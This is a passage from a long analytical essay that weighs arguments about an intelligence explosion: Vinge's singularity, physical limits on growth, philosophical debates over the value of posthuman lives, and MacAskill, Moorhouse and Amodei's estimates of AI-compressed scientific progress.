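That bolder idea is closer to what Vernor Vinge had in mind. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into the problem when he tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quotes the letter in a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

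Vinge (1993) applied this idea to history in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he writes, "our models must be discarded". He thought that science fiction writers had noticed this first. They used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully, they found that the future became unknowable much sooner, as if behind what he calls an opaque wall.

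Vinge distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which is a human-level mind that runs very fast, from a strongly superhuman one, which differs in more than speed. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. If strong superhumanity is possible, people may be in the dog's position, unable to understand such a mind's ideas even with an explanation. But Vinge says he has "only analogies to point to" for the period after superhuman minds arrive. Dogs lack language and mathematics, and it is unclear how much people, who have both, would be unable to understand.

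He also makes specific predictions about a future he describes as hidden from us. He expects superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He argues that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, since one that stayed the same size would end up repeating itself. He says he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Most of these predictions could be wrong, but they show that he thinks we can say something about that future.

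### The reply from chess

The usual reply to Vinge accepts his starting point. If you could predict every move a chess program would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. *Chess and Informatics* reports that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its programmers could not play that well, so they had to give up knowing what moves it would make, but they still knew that it would try to win.

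Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes the same point about human players in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't guess Kasparov's next move any better than he can guess an ordinary grandmaster's, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win when the two play each other. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

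Someone who can't predict a player's moves can still have real information about the game. A thought experiment on Arbital illustrates this. Suppose that Deep Blue has twenty legal moves, and you know so little about chess that you give each one a probability of 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

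A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the move probably has an advantage you missed.

So a forecaster can predict a result without knowing how it will come about. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing mysterious in this. If he sets his thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. In both cases a system keeps adjusting towards a target, and the forecaster knows the target.

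The reply is limited because chess has fixed rules and a known definition of winning. Defenders of Popper can fairly object that no new concepts arise during a game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would not be confined to a known set of moves.

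The forecaster also learns only as much about the result as the goal specifies. If the friend in the car had said "I'm taking you somewhere you'll like", and you trusted his judgement and his driving, you could predict that you would like the place but not whether it would be a beach or a restaurant. Similarly, people who assume a successful intelligence explosion can expect a good result without knowing what it will consist of.

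### Trends and physical limits

Forecasters can sometimes predict results without relying on anyone's goals. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, from about 60 to about 65,000. He was roughly right, although he could not have described most of the engineering behind the increase. Albright found the same kind of success among the 1967 forecasts about computers. But a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and Popper insists later in his book that a trend is not a law.

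Physical laws are more dependable, and some of them limit prediction. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a ball in a pinball machine. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces the uncertainty is about 240 million times larger, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk. No mind, however intelligent, can predict the ball's path beyond that point, because it could never measure the starting position accurately enough. Yet anyone can predict that gravity will bring the ball to the bottom of the machine.

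Physics also limits growth, including growth in energy use. The sunlight arriving at the top of Earth's atmosphere carries about 174,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), roughly 8,700 times the average rate of about 20 terawatts at which people now use energy. If energy use grew by 2% a year, about the pace of recent decades, it would match that sunlight in 458 years (ln 8,700 ÷ ln 1.02). At 10% a year, it would take 95 years.

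| Ceiling | Multiple of present use | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700 | 458 | 95 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,544 | 321 |

Errors in the inputs hardly matter. If present use were twice as high, it would reach the first ceiling 35 years sooner at 2% growth a year, and only seven years sooner at 10%.

Fusion reactors would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates the same amount back into space. If reactors on the ground produced a further 174,000 terawatts, the planet would have to radiate about 2.4 times as much heat as it does now. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about a quarter. On this rough calculation,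 the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 85°C.

People could move their industry into space, and eventually to other stars, but they could not travel faster than light, so the volume of space they could reach grows at most with the cube of the time spent travelling. During the second century of travel, that volume increases at most eightfold. Over the same century, the energy needs of an economy whose energy use grows by 10% a year increase almost 14,000-fold.

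Newcomb also used physics to declare things impossible, so anyone who sets a ceiling should worry about repeating his failure of nerve. Lord Kelvin calculated in 1862 that the Sun had probably not shone for as long as 100 million years. He was wrong by a factor of more than forty because he didn't know about nuclear fusion. He had missed a source of energy, but the principle that energy must come from somewhere still held, as it did for Clarke's physicist of 1890. A ceiling based on the conservation of energy or the speed of light could also turn out to be wrong, but it is much safer than one based on a list of known fuels.

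A better objection is that benefits don't have to grow in proportion to energy use. Lighting became thousands of times cheaper partly because lamps improved. But good LEDs already give 150 to 200 lumens of white light per watt, and the physical maximum is around 300, so there isn't much improvement left.

Holden Karnofsky makes a more general argument about economic growth on his blog. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support, on average, more than one economy of today's size. This doesn't prove that growth must stop, since no law of physics fixes how much value people can get from an atom, but anyone who expects growth to continue for that long needs to explain how an atom could support so much value.

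Muehlhauser's second premise therefore supports claims about the kinds of good the future may contain much more than claims about their quantity. People may one day enjoy something that nobody yet has a word for. But a human body runs on about 100 watts, so whatever people enjoy, all the sunlight reaching Earth could sustain at most 1.7 quadrillion of them, about 200,000 times the present population. Minds running on efficient computers might need far less power each, which would make the limit much higher but still finite.

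## Whether people can judge the worth of lives no one has lived

Physics limits how many people the future could support, but not how good each life could be. When applied to the quality of lives, Muehlhauser's second premise becomes a claim about value. People now may fail to foresee the best kinds of life, and they may also be unable to see what is good about them. Nick Bostrom has defended this view for more than twenty years. But if nobody can appreciate such lives, it is unclear how anyone could know that they are good.

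### Bostrom's larger space of lives

Bostrom is a leading transhumanist, meaning he wants people to use technology to go beyond present human limits. His essay "Transhumanist Values", from the early 2000s, begins by arguing that a chimpanzee lacks the brain to understand human ambitions, philosophy or the finer points of friendship. Human brains are biological too, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that they can grasp everything worth grasping. He thinks the lives open to humans are a small part of those that physics allows, and that some of the others could be extremely valuable.

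*Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a "mode of being" as a set of capacities and other general features of a life. A mode of being is posthuman if at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan, thought or emotion, goes far beyond what anyone today could reach without new technology. Bostrom argues that some posthuman modes of being would be very worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for people who are human now. The second claim needs its own argument, because even if it is wonderful to be a dolphin, it may not be good for a human to become one.

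The comparison with apes gives one real case of a good beyond the grasp of a whole species. It assumes that human culture is a good, which hardly anyone disputes, but the only judges are human and may favor their own culture. The comparison doesn't show that a larger mind has a better life overall, since the brain that lets people enjoy a string quartet also lets them worry about death.

Bostrom (2008) makes the case in *Letter from Utopia*, which is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self. The letter writer admits that words will fail him, so he asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life and how soon ordinary life covered it over. He says that moment is no closer to what he has than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. He also argues that people can enjoy music only because they have ears for it, so they should ask what other harmonies they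 are missing because they lack the right sense.

Vinge expected an opaque wall between present people and that future, but the letter promises that the reader will never meet one. The change would involve making life secure, enlarging the mind and raising well-being, and it could be as gradual as growing up. The letter also warns that many moths have burned chasing a brighter light, and it advises people to be cautious about redesigning their emotions until they are wise enough to do it well.

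Bostrom invented the letter writer, so the writer's claim that life in Utopia is wonderful is no evidence that it would be. The appeal to the reader's best moment is stronger, because readers can check it against their own memories. Most will agree that life is sometimes far better than usual and that they tend to forget this. But they would still be guessing if they concluded that life could be much better than anyone's best moments so far.

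### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both clearly prefer it. He thought this showed that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. If the pig disagrees, he argued, that is because it knows only its own side of the question.

Nobody alive can pass Mill's test for judging posthuman lives, because nobody has lived one. Like Mill's pig, people now know only their own kind of life. This applies equally to enthusiasts such as Bostrom and to sceptics who say a posthuman life would be cold and empty.

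A posthuman who remembered being human might later be able to judge between the two lives, but having experienced both would not be enough to qualify her. Mill thought that people who have known both higher and lower pleasures often lose their capacity for the higher ones through neglect and settle for the lower, which makes them poor judges. A posthuman might instead lose her capacity for human pleasures, so that she could remember every football match she ever watched but no longer be able to care who won.

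### Paul's vampires

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, argues that people face this difficulty in their own lives. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks you to imagine that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. All your friends have done it, and they tell you they love their new lives and would never go back. They assure you that modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens. When you ask what it is like, they say you have to be a vampire to know.

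People usually make big personal choices by imagining each possible future and asking which they would prefer. You can't do that when deciding whether to become a vampire, because you can't imagine being one. You could rely on friends who have already become vampires, but they now have the preferences of vampires, while you are still human.

Paul says an experience can transform someone by teaching them something they could not have learned otherwise, or by changing what they care about. Tasting a durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, usually does only the first. In a talk published by the website Edge, Paul reports that some people call it the king of fruits and others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. She says the value of its taste to you is in a sense "not defined" until you have tasted one. You can still try one out of curiosity, since little depends on the choice.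 Becoming a vampire would permanently transform you in both ways, and a posthuman life presumably would too.

Paul allows that you could decide impersonally, by looking at how such changes usually turn out for people, but she finds this unsatisfying when the life in question is your own. Governments routinely decide this way, however, and nobody expects a health minister to imagine being each patient. Her complaint therefore has less force against a claim about what would benefit people in general. But no one has lived the lives in question here, so there are no results to look at.

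Her own solution is to choose based on whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015) explains in *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, that this discovery has value whether the experience turns out good or bad. That may be a reason to become a vampire, but it doesn't support Muehlhauser's claim that the new lives would be good.

### Estimating a value without knowing the experience

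Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, agree with Paul that nobody can know beforehand what a completely new experience is like. They deny that this prevents anyone from estimating its value. Most people have never spent a year in solitary confinement, but they can tell that it would be terrible.

Their main example uses Mary, a character from an earlier thought experiment, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary reads that a travelling funfair has a "Mystery Closet", which gives customers an experience almost none of them has had before. Thousands have tried it, all of them valued it greatly, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent reason to go in. If she reads instead that half of people like durian and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each outcome a 50% probability.

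They add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date might one day lead to parenthood, another experience nobody can know in advance. If the possibility of such an experience made an option impossible to weigh, hardly anyone could rationally decide anything. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* points out that her argument works only if people cannot determine even the *approximate* value of an experience they have not had, which is hard to believe about solitary confinement.

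Dougherty and colleagues list three sources of evidence about an unfamiliar experience: what others say about it, how others behave, and how closely it resembles something you have already experienced. The first two are missing for lives no one has lived, which leaves only resemblance. Bostrom relies on resemblance in his letter when he asks readers to remember their best moment, but it is weaker evidence the more the new life differs from theirs.

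None of this refutes the claim that the benefits *could* exceed what people can imagine. Paul's argument even supports it a little, since if experience is the only way to learn what some lives are like, people may well be missing something. But it does make any estimate of the benefits very uncertain. Suppose a good year of present life counts as 1, and a posthuman year might be worth −5, 1 or 20. Two people agree on these three possibilities but not on their probabilities:

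| | Worth −5 | Worth 1 | Worth 20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful estimate | 30% | 40% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Cautious estimate | 50% | 40% | 10% | −0.1 |

They disagree about whether the change is worth making, and no existing evidence could settle the disagreement. If the best case were worth 2,000 instead of 20, even the cautious estimate would rise to 197.9, unless utility were capped.

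Changing people gradually could supply some of the missing evidence. Arvan notes in *Transformative Experiences* that some philosophers think such experiences transform people to varying degrees. The first person to gain a slightly wider range of hearing would remember ordinary hearing, so she would be a fairly good judge in Mill's sense, and she could tell everyone else whether it was worth having. Others could then follow and try the next step. But people can approve of every step and still end up somewhere bad, because each step may alter the judgement of the person who takes it. It would help if some people remained unchanged and the early steps were reversible.

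### Agar's case for staying close to human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts that technology might greatly increase human capacities, but he doubts that people today should want it to. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he defends moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond the present human range. He thinks enhancements are valuable up to a point, after which larger ones can be worth less to the people who get them.

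Agar's reason is that people value many activities for what doing them involves as well as for the result. Someone who jogs on Sundays can imagine, if only faintly, what a champion marathon runner goes through. If engineered legs carried the champion round the course in four minutes, her time would be much better, but most of what the jogger admired would be gone. Agar thinks radical enhancement would do the same to much of human life. The new goods might be very great by some objective measure and still give people as they are now little reason to want them.

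He also doubts that people's approval of a change after they have undergone it shows that the change was good. In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with calm copies who recommend the change to everyone else. The copies' contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to join them.

Bostrom had already offered an answer to such objections in "Transhumanist Values". He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it fully and were thinking clearly. A man who has never heard jazz, and doesn't want to, might love it if he did, and in that sense jazz is already one of his values. Posthuman goods could likewise be values people already hold without realising it.

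This test works well for jazz, because the man can get to know jazz and remain much the same person. But fully knowing a posthuman life might require a posthuman mind. In that case, the test would measure what the new mind wants, and Agar could reply that body snatchers pass it too.

Agar's objection is about what people today have reason to want for themselves. It does not settle whether remote goods benefit those who have them. A hunter twenty thousand years ago might have seen no value in a string quartet, but quartets are good for people who love them. The objection therefore matters most on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, a life can be very valuable even if nobody today would want it.

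Vaccari (2019) is harsher in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, arguing that Bostrom needs a universal basis for judging posthuman lives better and that the attempt to provide one fails, leaving posthumanity "an unintelligible concept with no moral force". This is too strong for posthuman lives close to our own. We can understand what it means to be a healthy woman of 170 with an excellent memory, and most people could list some advantages of being her. Vaccari's criticism has more force against the letter writer's claim that what he feels is as far beyond feelings as what he thinks is beyond thoughts.

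### Williams and the woman of 342

Some critics object even to endless life, which people have always wanted. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argues that such a life would be a bad one. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 but has stayed 42 for three hundred years by drinking an elixir of life. Everything bores her, and she finally refuses another dose and dies.

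Williams says that endless life would be worth wanting only if the person who lives on is still me and the life suits the aims I have now in wanting to survive. If my character stays the same, I will eventually have had every experience that could mean much to someone of that character, and I will end up bored, like Elina. If my character keeps changing so that I don't get bored, the later person's life may have little to do with anything I wanted.

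The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people can go on enjoying many pleasures indefinitely. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can may be worthwhile only once, but people return to good food, music and friends for as long as they live, provided they don't have too much at a time. This reply is convincing for a life of a few centuries, but it is harder to be sure that it holds for a million years.

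Transhumanists often answer that a mind could keep growing, as Vinge thought an immortal mind would have to. That avoids boredom but raises Williams's other worry, that the mind would lose its connection with the person who wanted to survive. Ordinary life suggests that this loss is bearable if it happens slowly. A girl who wants to live on a farm with twelve ponies when she is eight is usually glad at eighty to have lived, although she never got the ponies and stopped wanting them long ago.

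In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Hayden's joke that he is willing to grapple with the philosophical issues of longer life "for as many centuries as it takes". The prospect of boredom after three hundred years doesn't justify dying at eighty, since people could be allowed to stop living once they got bored. Williams himself thought that death usually comes too early. He argued against a life that can't end, whereas Muehlhauser's hopes require only a much longer one.

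### *Deep Utopia* and the lack of anything to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers the related worry that people might have nothing left worth doing. According to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls most earlier utopias "shallow" because they still have problems and just handle them better. For example, people in a shallow utopia still fall ill, but everyone gets good free health care.

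Bostrom asks what would happen if technology could do everything better than people. People would lose paid work, and they would also have less reason to do many other things. Nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill kept them equally fit, or go shopping if a machine could predict their taste better than they could. Parents might wonder whether a robot would do a better job of putting the children to bed.

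He argues that life could still be good because people could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some real purposes would survive because they are tied to other people and to the past. For example, a girl may want her father at her birthday dinner even if a robot cooks very well.

The philosopher Bernard Suits examined artificial goals in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He argued that people in utopia would have nothing to do but play games, and that this could be an ideal life. But he ended by worrying that most people would not find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful. If so, people may not be satisfied by a goal they know they invented to pass the time.

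Present life offers some evidence on both sides. Many people care intensely about chess or football, although nothing outside the game depends on the score, and many others become unhappy when they retire. Neither example shows how people would feel if *nobody* needed their help. Most of Bostrom's answers depend on familiar goods, such as play, pleasure and family. They may show that a future that people can picture would be worth living in, but they don't help them judge the kind he describes in his letter as beyond imagination.

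### Why written utopias put readers off

Holden Karnofsky looked for an attractive description of a very good future and found that the academic study of utopias belonged mainly to literary critics. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he concludes that utopias tend to sound dull because nothing goes wrong, uniform because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because too much has changed at once.

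He illustrates this with *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day, have plenty of food and spend their free time on art, chess and tennis. Karnofsky thinks nearly every detail would be an improvement for most people. Yet when he pictures the place, he sees false smiles and half-hearted tennis, and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

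Karnofsky also ran a survey, which he reports in *Visualizing Utopia*. He chose the most appealing utopias he could find, added some of his own, and had several hundred people recruited through Positly, an online survey service, rate them on a five-point scale. No utopia averaged 4 or higher. Single features did much better. The statements that no one goes hungry, that there is no violent conflict, and that there is no discrimination by race or gender all scored at least 4.5.

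The best-scoring utopia let people do whatever they liked as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. This surprised Karnofsky because the respondents leaned heavily to the left, and a utopia he had written around government scored very badly. But the winning description also said that everyone was wealthy and fulfilled and had strong friendships, which must have helped, though a version without that ending still came third.

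People could have given these worlds an average below 4 without hating them. A score of 3.5 could mean that most respondents mildly approved, or that half gave 5 and half gave 2, which would fit Karnofsky's view that one way of life rarely suits everyone. The respondents were also rating a short description, which may leave out most of what would make life in these worlds good, just as a paragraph about a marriage would leave out most of what makes it good.

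Yudkowsky (2009) gives a different explanation in *Eutopia is Scary*. He thinks authors make their utopias safe and comforting, whereas a eutopia, meaning a future that was actually very good, would frighten us. He asks how Benjamin Franklin would react to being dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened.

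Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world where he would feel out of place. He added every arguably good idea that offended him, including a taboo on discussing science in public, so that nobody would spoil a discovery for anyone else. To his surprise, the world began to attract him, and he started to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be good. This may mean that his first reaction was wrong, but it may equally show how quickly people can talk themselves into something by imagining it in detail, which he warns against.

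### Whether dislike counts against a future

How much a bad first reaction should count against a future depends on how often people would dislike a good one. Suppose that, among futures very unlike the present, people would dislike nine out of ten bad ones and eight out of ten good ones. Someone who thinks such a future is 50% likely to be good, and then learns that people dislike it, should lower that probability only to 47%. If people would dislike just two out of ten good futures, the probability should fall to 18%.

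The example of Franklin suggests that people would dislike many good futures, but it is a guess about a man we can't ask. Karnofsky makes a similar guess when he says that today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago.

The reason for the dislike matters too. A reader who recoils from *Walden Two* because its members must follow a code of conduct and may not thank each other has noticed something specific, and may well be right. Karnofsky partly imagined the pressure not to complain, but even this may reflect experience, since real communities where everyone claims to be happy have often had ways of dealing with people who weren't. A reader who dislikes a world only because it seems strange has learned much less about it.

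People's dislike of a future is not evidence that it would be good. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur and points out that most possible changes would make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) likewise treat very good futures as a narrow target in *No Easy Eutopia*.

Karnofsky would rather not rely on first reactions. He thinks many features of modern life would horrify someone from three hundred years ago, but that a person who had lived through all three centuries might feel all right about them. People could have dropped the experiments that failed along the way. He therefore thinks it reasonable to resist a very different world until people have reached it gradually, through such experiments. An intelligence explosion that packed a century of technological progress into a few years would give people much less time for them.

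## What known science already allows, and what would slow it down

Muehlhauser's third premise is that a shortage of intelligence holds humanity back much more than the laws of physics do. For this to be true, physics must permit far better lives than people have now, and extra intelligence must be most of what it takes to reach them. He supports the first condition with a method from the engineer Eric Drexler.

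### Exploratory engineering

Drexler, who began promoting molecular nanotechnology in the 1980s, calls his method exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a machine that nobody can build yet, relying only on well-tested science and leaving wide margins wherever the details are uncertain. If the design still works, it sets a lower bound on what technology can eventually do. Later engineers will know more and will probably do better.

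Space travel is a good precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates a rocket's final speed to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, although nobody had built such an engine. Hydrogen engines now have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, and escaping the Earth takes 11.2. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, the rocket must weigh at least e^(11.2/4.4), or about 13, times as much as whatever escapes. That is hard but possible. Bickerton, who declared a shot at the Moon impossible in 1926, could have learned this from the equation, though nobody could have used it to predict who would go or when.

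Muehlhauser's "bare minimum" has the same limitation. It is a lower bound on what people *could* do, and they may do less. Half a century after people last landed on the Moon, for example, nobody has built a base there. His list is also less rigorous than Drexler's designs, because he mostly points out that no law of physics forbids something, which is easier than showing how it would work.

### Pain, ageing, atoms and simulated worlds

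Some people are born unable to feel pain, so a life without it is possible. Many of them injure themselves badly because they don't notice burns or broken bones, and some die young. Muehlhauser answers that a body could carry the same warnings without the hurt, as he says AI systems already do. The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build something like this for leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands. Sensors in a glove set off a sound or a light when the pressure became dangerous, but the patients ignored it. When Brand changed the signal to an electric shock, they switched the device off whenever they wanted to do something that would trigger it. A warning built into the brain might work better, but Brand's experience suggests that pain protects people partly because it is unpleasant and they can't turn it off.

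Physics doesn't require ageing either. A living body takes in energy and can use some of it for repairs, so it need not wear out as a machine does. Muehlhauser's jellyfish is a discouraging model, however. When injured or starving, it turns back into a polyp, the stage before adulthood, and grows up again. A person who did the same would presumably lose the memories that made a longer life worth having. People who didn't age would also still die of other causes. Young adults in rich countries die at a rate of very roughly one in 2,000 a year, and if everyone kept that rate for life, the average person would live for about 2,000 years.

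Muehlhauser would deal with accidents by keeping backup copies of people's minds on computers. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and nobody knows how much a working copy would need beyond the wiring.

The case for atom-by-atom manufacture is stronger because nature already does some of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that cells contain molecular machines that build proteins from instructions in DNA. Engineers have also moved single atoms. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms at a temperature close to absolute zero. But assembling a gram of diamond at one atom a second would take 1.6 quadrillion years. Bacteria avoid this problem because each one contains thousands of protein-building machines and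 can copy itself in as little as twenty minutes.

No one yet knows whether people could build a general-purpose machine of this kind, able to make a car as well as a banana. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to place individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that the machinery in cells works without fingers. Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and can't make steel or silicon. Neither proved his case. Even if Drexler is right, cheap assembly would not make housing as plentiful as air, because a house also needs land and many people want to live in the same places.

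Simulated worlds need a computer that can generate the world and a way to deliver the experience to someone's nervous system, and the first is much further along. Muehlhauser imagines people spending a lifetime on Pandora, the moon in the film *Avatar*. A computer would only have to simulate what visitors could notice, not every atom, and computers already draw convincing landscapes. Delivering the whole experience to the nervous system is harder. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which send sound to the auditory nerve as electrical signals, so artificial sensation is possible. But an implant has about twenty electrodes, while a healthy ear has about 3,500 cells that pass sound to the nerve. Nobody has done anything comparable for all the senses at once.

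Physics seems to permit most of the list, although the only evidence for the more ambitious items is that nobody has found a law against them. The second part of the premise is harder to judge. People have wanted longer lives for thousands of years, and it is unclear how much sooner they would achieve this if far more intelligence were available.

### A century of progress in a decade

The most explicit calculation is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, and then whether AI could supply it. Their equation comes from the economics of growth:

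growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The power of −2.4 accounts for easy discoveries running out, so when technology is twice as good, the same effort improves it about five times more slowly.

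Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, and the rest follows from that.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth of technology | 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 | 1.25% a year |
| Extra effort needed to go ten times as fast | 10^(1/0.75) | 21.5 times |
| Further growth in effort needed to keep going that fast for ten years | 1.40^10 | 29 times |
| Total increase in effort | 21.5 × 29 | About 620 times |

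This assumes that effort jumps at the start. If effort grows steadily instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the requirement is roughly 1,000 times. Solving the equation exactly gives closer to 2,700, but the difference hardly matters to their argument because they expect AI to supply much more than either figure.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that the research effort available from AI is growing about 25-fold a year, with a factor of ten coming from better training and 2.5 from a larger stock of computers to run the models. Its conservative scenario assumes that training runs no longer get bigger, that AI systems don't speed up their own improvement, and that growth has slowed to fivefold a year by the time AI does as much research as all human researchers together. Ten years at that rate would still multiply research effort by about ten million, which in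 the paper's model is enough for about three centuries of ordinary progress.

The weak point is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that thinking contributes 70% of research effort and physical work 30%. If the physical side doesn't grow at all, the requirement rises from about 620 times to about 7,400, which they round up to 10,000. Ten million still seems like plenty, but their formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment, although at a worsening rate. If research needs the two in roughly fixed proportions, extra thinking adds nothing beyond some point.

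The economist Phil Trammell gave them another reason for caution, which they report in a footnote. AI researchers would presumably begin with problems that many can work on at once, and would later have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. He suggested a formula in which progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. Under this formula, ten million times the effort makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, only 13 times its normal rate of 1.5%. They need growth of ten times the normal rate, and the formula doesn't account for easy discoveries running out. The large surplus in one reasonable model therefore almost disappears in another, and nobody has data on research efforts near this size to choose between them.

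MacAskill and Moorhouse still think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress will happen in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reaches a similar figure through a different argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He expects this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in five to ten years.

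He bases this on how discoveries happen in biology, where he used to work. In his view, about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they could often have made them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If discoveries depend mainly on someone being clever enough to see a connection, he argues, then more cleverness should produce them at least ten times as fast.

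His main forecasts for those five to ten years are:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases;
- a fall of 95% or more in both cases of cancer and deaths from it;
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and of most genetic disease;
- cures for most mental illness;
- a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei says many of the details will prove wrong. Some are optimistic even if the general picture is right. He supports the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, but at that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take 148 years. He supports the lifespan forecast by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. Most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem, as he acknowledges. His better evidence is that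 some drugs, he says, lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, though many treatments that work in rodents fail in people.

Amodei is more careful about speed than this list might suggest. He rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days, and borrows a question from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. He asks in the same way what else would run short if intelligence were abundant, and lists five things:

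1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
2. **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
3. **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
4. **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
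5. **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and computation takes some minimum of energy.

Because of the first of these, he doubts that a century of progress in biology could fit into a single year. He also expects mind uploading, which Muehlhauser counts on for backup copies, to take longer than ten years, though he is almost certain it is possible in principle. He thinks intelligence will gradually make it possible to get around most of the other limits, for instance through new laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

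Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he says in the essay that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe AI's benefits. That is a reason to check his arguments, but his list of limits is more useful than most sceptics' lists.

### Hanson's three eras

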